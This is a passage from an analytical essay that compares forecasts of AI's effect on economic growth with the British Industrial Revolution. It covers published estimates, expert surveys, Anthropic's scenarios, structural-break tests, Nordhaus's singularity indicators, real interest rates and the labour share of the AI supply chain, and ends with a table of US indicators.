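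equivalent rise today = British rise × (yearly variation today / yearly variation then)

The British rise of 0.95 points then corresponds to about 0.8 points in the leading economies now, which is how he arrives at 2.8%.

Years with ten times the average growth were common in Britain then and are rare now because the average was much lower then. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of three percentage points in both periods. With an average of 0.07%, about 42% of years would exceed ten times the average, or 0.7%. With an average of 2%, ten times the average is 20%, which is six standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. A fifteenfold rise therefore took British growth to a rate that people had often seen in single years, whereas a fifteenfold rise now would take it far beyond past experience.

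This is a good argument against the ratio. It is a weaker argument for 2.8%, for three reasons.

Some of the variation in the early figures is error. Historians reconstructed medieval output from manorial accounts and prices, and mistakes in these sources look like good and bad years. If a third of the recorded variation were error, the equivalent rise today would be 1.2 points instead of 0.8.

The measure also depends on how steady growth is. If recessions became milder, a smaller acceleration would count as a new Industrial Revolution, although people would gain less from it.

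Finally, year-to-year variation is the wrong comparison for a lasting change, because good and bad years cancel out over decades. The revival in American productivity growth after 1997 was twice the rise that Clancy's measure requires, but it soon faded and is not considered an industrial revolution. Year-to-year variation does help in judging how soon people would notice a change.

### Fourteen published estimates

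Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, listed fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu's) to 2.8, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The numbers in the list are not directly comparable. The two high ones, from Korinek and Suh's simulation and Epoch AI's GATE model, are total growth rates, so the additions from AI are nearer 16 and 27 points. Epoch AI's number is for the whole world, while most of the others are for the United States or Europe. Some estimates are for TFP, some for output per hour and some for GDP, and the same AI would add more to GDP growth than to TFP growth.

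The twelve low estimates are also not independent of one another. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year, citing two of the other estimates on the list. In their model, that gain makes GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast a gain for Europe of about 1% over five years, or 0.2 points a year. They used Acemoglu's method and nearly the same inputs, but spread the gain over five years instead of ten, which by itself doubles the yearly figure. The European Central Bank's estimate also uses his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, shares his assumption that firms will find only 23% of the exposed tasks worth automating.

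The high estimates are not quite forecasts either. Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, said he does not predict average American growth of 30% over the next ten years, although the model produces it with some reasonable inputs.

Official forecasters are near the bottom of the range. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's budget forecaster, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and to leave output 1% higher by 2036. The CBO first included an adjustment for AI in its baseline in February 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS worries that the government is already counting on this small gain to offset the cost of trade frictions and lower immigration, when even that much may not arrive.

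### What economists and AI workers expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public.

The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. This is slightly more optimistic than the forecasts of official and private forecasters, who typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

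Respondents also gave forecasts for three AI scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. Capabilities counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The average economist gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%.

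Karger and colleagues call these shifts large but not unprecedented. Measured in percentage points, they are at least as large as the British acceleration, since 3.5% is one point above the economists' ordinary forecast and 1.8 points above the official long-run figure. These shifts also leave out part of the productivity gain. In this version the economists expect the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, so output per worker would grow about half a point a year faster than output per adult.

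The economists' forecast is hard to accept because it responds so little to the AI described. An economy with machines that can do most physical and mental work as cheaply as people would have to run into very strong bottlenecks to grow by only 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* shows that the economists were themselves unsure, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% for growth in the rapid version.

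Some economists justified their forecasts by noting that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. But reasoning from precedent fails when growth changes in an unprecedented way. In the eighteenth century, it would have ruled out population and output per head growing together, a combination that Broadberry thinks was new in Britain.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that American output per hour would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 through 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.2%, so Brynjolfsson will win if output per hour grows by roughly 1% a year for the rest of the decade. But 1.8% is below the postwar average, so he could win without a growth break.

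### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. American GDP grows by 2.4% in the year to 2030 in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. These rates are continuously compounded, so at 15.4% GDP rises by 16.6% over the year.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes its modest case as about as important as the internet and its substantial case as bigger than the internet or the railway. Diane Coyle, on the Bennett School of Public Policy's blog, compares the extreme case to China's quarter-century of rapid growth. If anything, that comparison is too mild, because growth in the East Asian economies peaked at about 12% a year, according to Epoch AI, and those countries were copying existing technology.

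Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say they are not predictions, but people quote them as if they were. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the extreme scenario in an October 2026 lecture to say that American GDP could reach about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes this as a rise of nearly 50% in four years, but from the article's own figure of $30.77 trillion the rise would be 43%. Korinek and colleagues measure their 49% rise from 2024.

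Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted growth of 10–15%, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). In the same article, an Oxford researcher dismisses such numbers, arguing that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the economy, total output would rise by only 20%. But a 20% rise spread over ten years would add 1.8 points to annual growth, nearly twice the British acceleration during the industrial revolution.

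### Income per head in 2040

The table converts these forecasts into income per head in 2040. Most are forecasts of total GDP, so the calculation subtracts population growth of 0.33% a year, the rate at which Korinek and colleagues assume the workforce grows. Their scenarios follow the published path to 2030, then keep the 2030 growth rate for ten years. The other rows use a constant rate from 2026. The CBO's row adds its estimate to the 2% growth that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI.

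American GDP per head grew by about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024, according to a Dallas Fed chart that the finance site Moneywise describes. That made the average American about 18 times as rich. The last column shows how many years of 1.9% growth would produce the same gain.

| Forecast | GDP growth per year | Income per head in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Years needed at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2.0% | 1.26 | 12 |
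| CBO | 2.1% | 1.28 | 13 |
| Anthropic, modest | 2.4% in 2030 | 1.33 | 15 |
| Survey median, every group | 2.5% | 1.35 | 16 |
| Survey, economists, rapid AI | 3.5% | 1.55 | 23 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 5.4% in 2030 | 1.9 | 34 |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 3.6–6.8 | 68–102 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 15.4% in 2030 | 6.4 | 98 |

None of these forecasts would match the gain since 1870 by 2040. The extreme scenario would match it around 2047 if its growth continued. The ratio scale's 29% a year would make people 36 times as rich by 2040, twice the gain since 1870. This is another reason not to read that rate as "as big as the Industrial Revolution".

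In the substantial scenario, growth is only about three times the rate without AI, far short of Britain's fifteenfold rise. Yet income per head would grow 2.5-fold by about 2046, a gain that took Britain from 1822 to 1913. Moll and Imas put the top of their "reasonable baseline" at 4–5% a year, which is at the lower end of this scenario's range. So economists who reject explosive growth still allow for a rise in income that, if growth stayed at that rate for two decades, would be comparable in size with Britain's in the nineteenth century and several times as fast.

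The forecast in the extreme row is probably too high. In that scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks in 2030. The model caps the share at 62% because it covers only cognitive work, so the share could only about double after 2030. Unless machines also took over physical work, growth would almost certainly fall back well before 2040.

The date when growth speeds up matters as much as the rate it reaches. If an economy grew by 2% a year until 2035 and by 30% a year after that, income per head in 2040 would be 4.2 times its 2026 level, less than it would be with 15% growth throughout. A forecaster who expects explosive growth in the late 2030s can agree with a sceptic about nearly everything before then.

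Income per head is also a poor guide to who gets the money. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5% higher, and almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other occupations. British workers' pay also lagged behind output during Engels' pause, though population growth was probably the main cause then.

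### Why people who agree about AI disagree about growth

A common explanation for the spread of forecasts is that AI researchers expect machines that can do everything and economists do not. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) explains the published estimates this way. This explanation fits Cunningham's list fairly well, because the low estimates mostly consider what models could do in 2023 or 2024, and the two high ones assume that AI goes on to automate most work.

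Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the same future, and found that the groups barely differed on how fast AI will improve. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, AI experts 62%, superforecasters 55% and the public 59%. Experts disagreed mainly within each group. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from different views of how fast AI will improve.

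Such differences come partly from assumptions about adoption. The survey's scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how far regulation, habit and the difficulty of reorganising firms would delay its use. That judgement can change a forecast a lot. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 60% of the tasks it can do, and TFP rises by 13.4% in six years. If they used the same AI for only 20% of those tasks, the gain would be about 5%, or 0.8 points a year.

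Forecasters also disagree about how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones. If machines make 70% of tasks free, output ends up about twice as high with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 as with one of 0.3. Economists have no good measurement of this elasticity for an economy with advanced AI, so two people with identical views of the technology can reasonably make very different forecasts.

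Some of what Karger and colleagues count as disagreement about economics may still be disagreement about AI. In their rapid scenario, machines surpass people at *most* tasks, and respondents chose the scenario that best matched their expectations. One respondent may picture machines doing 70% of all work and another 99%, which is an enormous difference for growth. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, a survey would have to ask which tasks remain for people, and for how long.

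Survey evidence also suggests that people do not work out what their own views of AI imply for growth. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They then ran each complete set of answers through their model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3% a year in 2030, with the middle half of respondents between 3% and 10%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly for GDP growth in its own survey, the median answer was 2.5%.

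The samples and dates differ, and the gap depends on the model's assumptions, including how easily the economy can add capital. Still, a gap this large suggests that many people forecast growth by adding a little to past growth, and form their view of AI separately. This method has worked well because past growth is usually an excellent guide, but it cannot predict a break in the growth rate, whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

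## How could one tell early that growth has changed for good?

If AI raised growth from 2% to 15% a year, the growth figures would show it almost at once. A rise of one percentage point, about the size of Britain's acceleration during the Industrial Revolution, could take decades to confirm, because growth varies so much from year to year.

### How long a break takes to show

Economists look for a lasting change in growth with a structural-break test. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

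1. Pick a year and work out average growth before and after it.
2. Measure how much better those two averages fit the data than one average for the whole period.
3. Repeat for every other year, leaving out those near the start and the end, where one of the averages would depend on very few observations.
4. Take the year with the largest improvement, and work out how often data without any break would produce an improvement that large by chance.

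Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists three major advances of the previous fifteen years: tests for a break that do not need its date in advance, methods for estimating when a break happened, and tests that distinguish a broken trend from a series that drifts at random.

The test is less useful for early warning because analysts commonly drop 15% of the data at each end. With figures from 1950 to 2025, it cannot place a break later than about 2014.

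Random variation adds a further delay. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, an average over *n* years has a standard error of 2/√*n*. A rise of *d* points then equals two standard errors when

*n* = (2 × 2 / *d*)²

which gives 16 years for a rise of one point and about two years for a rise of three.

The standard deviation of yearly US GDP growth was about 2.8 percentage points from 1950 to 1984 and 1.7 points from 1985 to 2024, so two points is a reasonable round figure. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012) lists breaks in the variance of a series separately from breaks in its average, and this fall in volatility is an example of a break in variance. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a one-point rise in average growth takes 12 years to stand out from the yearly variation.

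The formula assumes the analyst already knows the old average and the date of the change. Someone who searches every date is likely to find a stretch that looks unusual by chance, so the threshold should be about three standard errors instead of two.

| Rise in yearly growth | Comparable case | Years to reach two standard errors | Years to reach three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Executives' expectations of AI | 64 | 144 |
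| 1 point | Britain after 1822 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 points | Roughly Anthropic's substantial scenario | 2 | 4 |
| 13 points | Anthropic's extreme scenario | under 1 | under 1 |

Even after these periods, the chance of detecting a real break is only about 50%, because random variation lowers the measured average as often as it raises it.

### The slowdown of 1973 and the revival of 1997

Growth in output per hour varies by roughly 1.5 points from year to year, less than GDP growth does, so a change in it shows a little sooner. In the United States it fell by 1.9 points after 1973. A fall of that size takes two or three years to reach two standard errors and five to six to reach three. A deep recession in 1974 and 1975 made the first years especially hard to interpret. In his 1979 book on the slowdown, the economist Edward Denison called its causes a mystery.

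The revival that began in 1997 raised growth in output per hour by 1.6 points. By the same arithmetic, that increase would have reached two standard errors after three or four years and three after eight, which is how long the revival lasted. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* applied formal break tests to data up to the end of 2004 and found signs that the acceleration had reached a plateau. Growth fell by more than half over the following years.

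A break test can therefore show that average growth has changed, but not that the change will last, which depends on its cause. Growth in American output per hour has been about one percentage point higher since early 2023. If that continued, the increase would reach two standard errors around 2032 and three around 2043. Economists who want an answer sooner have to look at other quantities that should shift if AI is changing how the economy grows.

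### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus worked out which quantities might give early signs of a lasting change in growth. He used "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. In his central simulation, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, labour is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, cheap machines take over a growing share of production without being limited by a shortage of workers.

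In a simplified version with a fixed amount of one kind of capital, machines that improve by 10% a year become ten times as productive in 24 years. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, each tenfold gain multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's by about 1.6. If capital's share of income starts at a third, it reaches 44% after 24 years, 56% after 48 and 67% after 72. Output grows by roughly 10% times capital's share, so growth rises from 3.3% to 6.7% a year over the 72 years, even though machines improve at the same rate throughout.

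Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists six signs that Nordhaus proposed:

- capital can easily replace labour;
- productivity growth speeds up;
- capital's share of income rises;
- the capital stock grows faster than output;
- information capital makes up a growing share of all capital;
- more and more productivity growth escapes the national accounts.

Capital goods should also become rapidly cheaper as the singularity approaches. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near, and *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his result as no singularity before 2100. According to Overcoming Bias, the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of the six predictions; productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that it would not approach 100% for generations.

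Stanford's researchers now update the exercise every month. They kept the indicators for productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital. They dropped substitutability and unrecorded productivity because both are hard to measure, and the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio may rise at first if machines accumulate before they can do enough work to raise output much, but it should fall once machines do nearly everything, because each unit of capital should then produce more. The researchers added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and other series, for a total of 12 indicators.

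For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and simulate thousands of alternative histories in which the trend stops in 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence, and six, including all three measures of growth in output and productivity, were neutral. They saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

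If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the 12 indicators would still have reached the mild level by chance. Six did, but that count overstates the evidence. Several indicators overlap, since three of them measure the weight of computers or software in the capital stock. The two with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have been rising since long before modern AI. They score highly because the method treats a continuing trend as evidence, but an old trend that continues is only a weak sign of a new break.

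Capital goods are not getting cheaper, since American prices of computer equipment have been rising. A chip shortage during a building boom would explain the rise, but such a shortage could as easily come before a lasting change in growth as before a disappointment.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Every indicator so far measures what has already happened, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth.

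A woman who earns $100,000 this year and expects $130,000 next year has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to her when she is richer. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her income, she will lend a dollar only if she gets back at least $1.30, plus a little for waiting. When most people are in her position, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate rises.

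Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per head, and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Estimates of σ range from about 0.2 to 2, and with σ at 2, growth of 30% would still give a real rate of 16%.

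Interest rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they would have no reason to save. A rise in rates alone therefore would not show whether people expected fast growth or extinction. Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, while extinction would make every share worthless.

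Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. In the data on inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher when growth forecasts were one point higher. When they compared changes instead of levels, the average was about 0.5 points across several versions of the test.

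Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in real interest rates, and usually much less, so ordinary movements in rates are a poor guide to growth. But if the coefficient of 0.5 held for extreme changes, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 14 percentage points to the real rate, which is too much for other influences to hide.

### Interest rates in 2026

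In May 2023 the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited low rates as a reason to doubt that AI able to do all human work would arrive within 20 years. Rates have since risen, and the 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bond yielded 3.05% in mid-July 2026 (Real Investment Advice, *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). At the auction on 20 August it yielded 2.973%, the highest auction result in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The record is 4.40%, set between 1998 and 2001.

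With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a real interest rate of 3% corresponds to the usual 2% growth in income per head. On a podcast recorded in March, when the real rate was 2.75%, Halperin similarly said that markets did not seem to expect 30% growth with strong confidence, though he thought such growth possible in the longer run (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

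His qualification about confidence matters because bond yields respond weakly to the mere possibility of faster growth. Suppose the normal real rate is 2% and investors think that growth of 30% might begin in 20 years. A 30-year bond would yield about 11% if they were certain of this, 4.1% if they gave it a 50% chance, and only 2.3% if they gave it a 10% chance. The bond's price today is the average of its values with and without the faster growth, weighted by probability. The bond is worth almost nothing to people who will be enormously rich, so a 10% chance of that future lowers its price by about 9%, which adds only a third of a point to the yield when spread over 30 years. A yield of 3% rules out near-certainty but is compatible with a chance of about one in four, if nothing else has raised rates.

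Other things have clearly raised real interest rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows jumps after the American tariff announcements and after the start of the war with Iran. Tipswatch attributes most of this year's rise to an inflation shock. Rates have also risen in other countries, according to the data company Haver Analytics, so American deficits and the AI boom cannot be the whole explanation. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* (Nagel, 2026) traces part of the slow movement in real rates to central banks reacting to inflation expectations that people form from their own experience. AI companies' borrowing to build data centres also raises rates, and would do so even if the investment turned out to be a mistake.

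Halperin accepts that growth of 5% would be hard to detect from long-term interest rates. By his estimate, these rates have risen by three or four percentage points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. Three extra points of growth would raise them by a similar amount or less.

### When good news about AI lowers rates

The direction of the effect is also disputed. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

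In the simplest asset-pricing model, this means each release lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 points. Neither is what one would expect from good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which increases demand for safe bonds. Bond owners may not be the people who will gain from AI, and may expect to lose. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

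The large number of releases makes the finding look more secure than it is. After correction for the number of maturities tested, the result is significant in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release but not in one of 30. If each of the thirty releases had lowered yields permanently by 0.1 percentage points, together they would have lowered them by three points in three years. That is hard to believe, so some of the effect was probably temporary or due to chance.

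In theory, interest rates might not rise even if people expect faster growth. The Ramsey rule links growth to higher rates by assuming that richer people value an extra dollar less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if AI kept creating new goods that people badly wanted, a dollar could stay valuable to people with very high incomes. Rates would also not rise if people cared only about their income relative to their neighbours'. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more when they may end up poor.

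Competition for wealth before transformative AI arrives could instead push interest rates up much further. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025), wages eventually go to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households control more of them. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand, which can raise one-year real rates to between 10% and 16%.

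These objections make interest rates a poor measure of moderate growth expectations, though still a useful check on extreme ones. A 30-year real rate of 8% with stable inflation would be hard to explain without AI, but a rate of 3% is weak evidence either way. Chow and colleagues also acknowledged, in the post that led to their paper, that the market might be wrong.

### How much labour the AI supply chain still needs

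British growth accelerated as production came to depend less on land. The equivalent today would be an AI industry that could expand without more workers.

To measure this, researchers would follow a dollar spent on AI services down the supply chain and add up every payment to workers. Suppose an AI company pays 15 cents of the dollar to its own staff, leaves 25 cents for its owners and pays 60 cents to suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity. If 40% of the suppliers' money ends up as wages, counting their own suppliers too, the total is

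0.15 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.39

so 39 cents go to labour. Researchers could estimate each stage separately, from chip design to power generation, and repeat the calculation every year. It needs no guess about future AI, because it concerns only what firms pay now.

A small industry can triple its sales every year by hiring workers from elsewhere, so its growth rate is a poor guide to how far it can grow. If AI services grew to half of national output and still paid 39 cents in the dollar to labour, they would need about a third of the country's labour, measured by pay. Further growth would then depend on finding more workers or raising their productivity, as it does now. The formula for the capital loop gives growth of about 3% a year per head for an entire economy with a labour share of 39%, and 24% for one with a labour share of 5%.

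Nobody has yet published a thorough estimate for AI, but Stanford's researchers track the reverse of this measure. Their network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. At 100%, machines would reproduce themselves without workers. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

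A low labour share in the AI industry would be convincing evidence of a lasting change in growth only if it stayed low as the industry grew. Chip makers currently charge far more than their costs, and their profits count as income from capital, so the labour share can look low even though making chips still takes many skilled people. Competition would shrink those profits and raise labour's share again. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, labour's share could also rise as the automated tasks became cheap.

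### If output moves too late

Some writers on AI risk think GDP is the wrong thing to watch, because the decisive events would come before output moved. A company with AI systems that did its research, or a government with a lasting military advantage from AI, could change the course of events while national output was still growing by 2% a year. In that case, it would be too late for others to intervene by the time official figures showed faster growth.

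The Industrial Revolution partly supports this argument. In DeLong's series, world output grew by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700, faster than in any earlier period except the half-century before 1350. Someone who had those figures and dismissed the earlier spell as an accident would first have suspected a new era in 1700, about a century after English productivity probably began to rise. But growth had already averaged 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500, compared with 0.06% over the previous thousand years, so a careful observer with these estimates, which no one had at the time, might have noticed a change sooner.

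The argument that GDP gives a late warning is strongest for dangers that do not depend on selling anything. GDP is a late sign of faster growth mainly when the change is small, since a jump of ten percentage points in the growth rate would show within a year. Research speed, the price of AI systems that can do a given job and the labour share of the AI supply chain should all move before output does, though each could move without output following.

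### The indicators together

The readings below are for the United States. The thresholds for output, output per hour and interest rates follow from the calculations above, and the others are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Value that would signal a break | Latest reading | What else could produce that reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 5% a year or more for four years | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026; 2–2.5% a year recently | Construction boom, one strong quarter |
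| Output per hour | 3.5% a year or more for five years | 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 | More equipment per worker, harder use of staff and machines |
| TFP adjusted for utilization | 2% a year or more for several years | −0.4% over the year to mid-2026 | Measurement error, unrecorded spending on reorganisation |
| Capital's share of income | A rise of ten points within a few years | Still on its long upward trend, July 2026 | Market power, older kinds of automation |
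| Information equipment as a share of all business equipment | Well above its peak in the early 2000s and still rising | Back to the levels of the early 2000s, July 2026 | Data-centre boom, dearer chips |
| Prices of computer equipment | Rapid and lasting falls | Rising at a 13.1% annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | Chip shortage |
| 30-year real interest rate | Well above the 4.4% record while inflation is calm | 2.973% on 20 August 2026 | War, tariffs, central-bank policy, borrowing by AI companies |
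| Labour share of the AI supply chain | Close to zero and staying there as the industry grows | No thorough estimate; capital's share in electronics flat or slightly down | For electronics: AI chips are only part of the industry |
| Electricity generation | Growth several times its past average for years | Slightly faster than average, July 2026 | Electric cars, new factories, hot summers |
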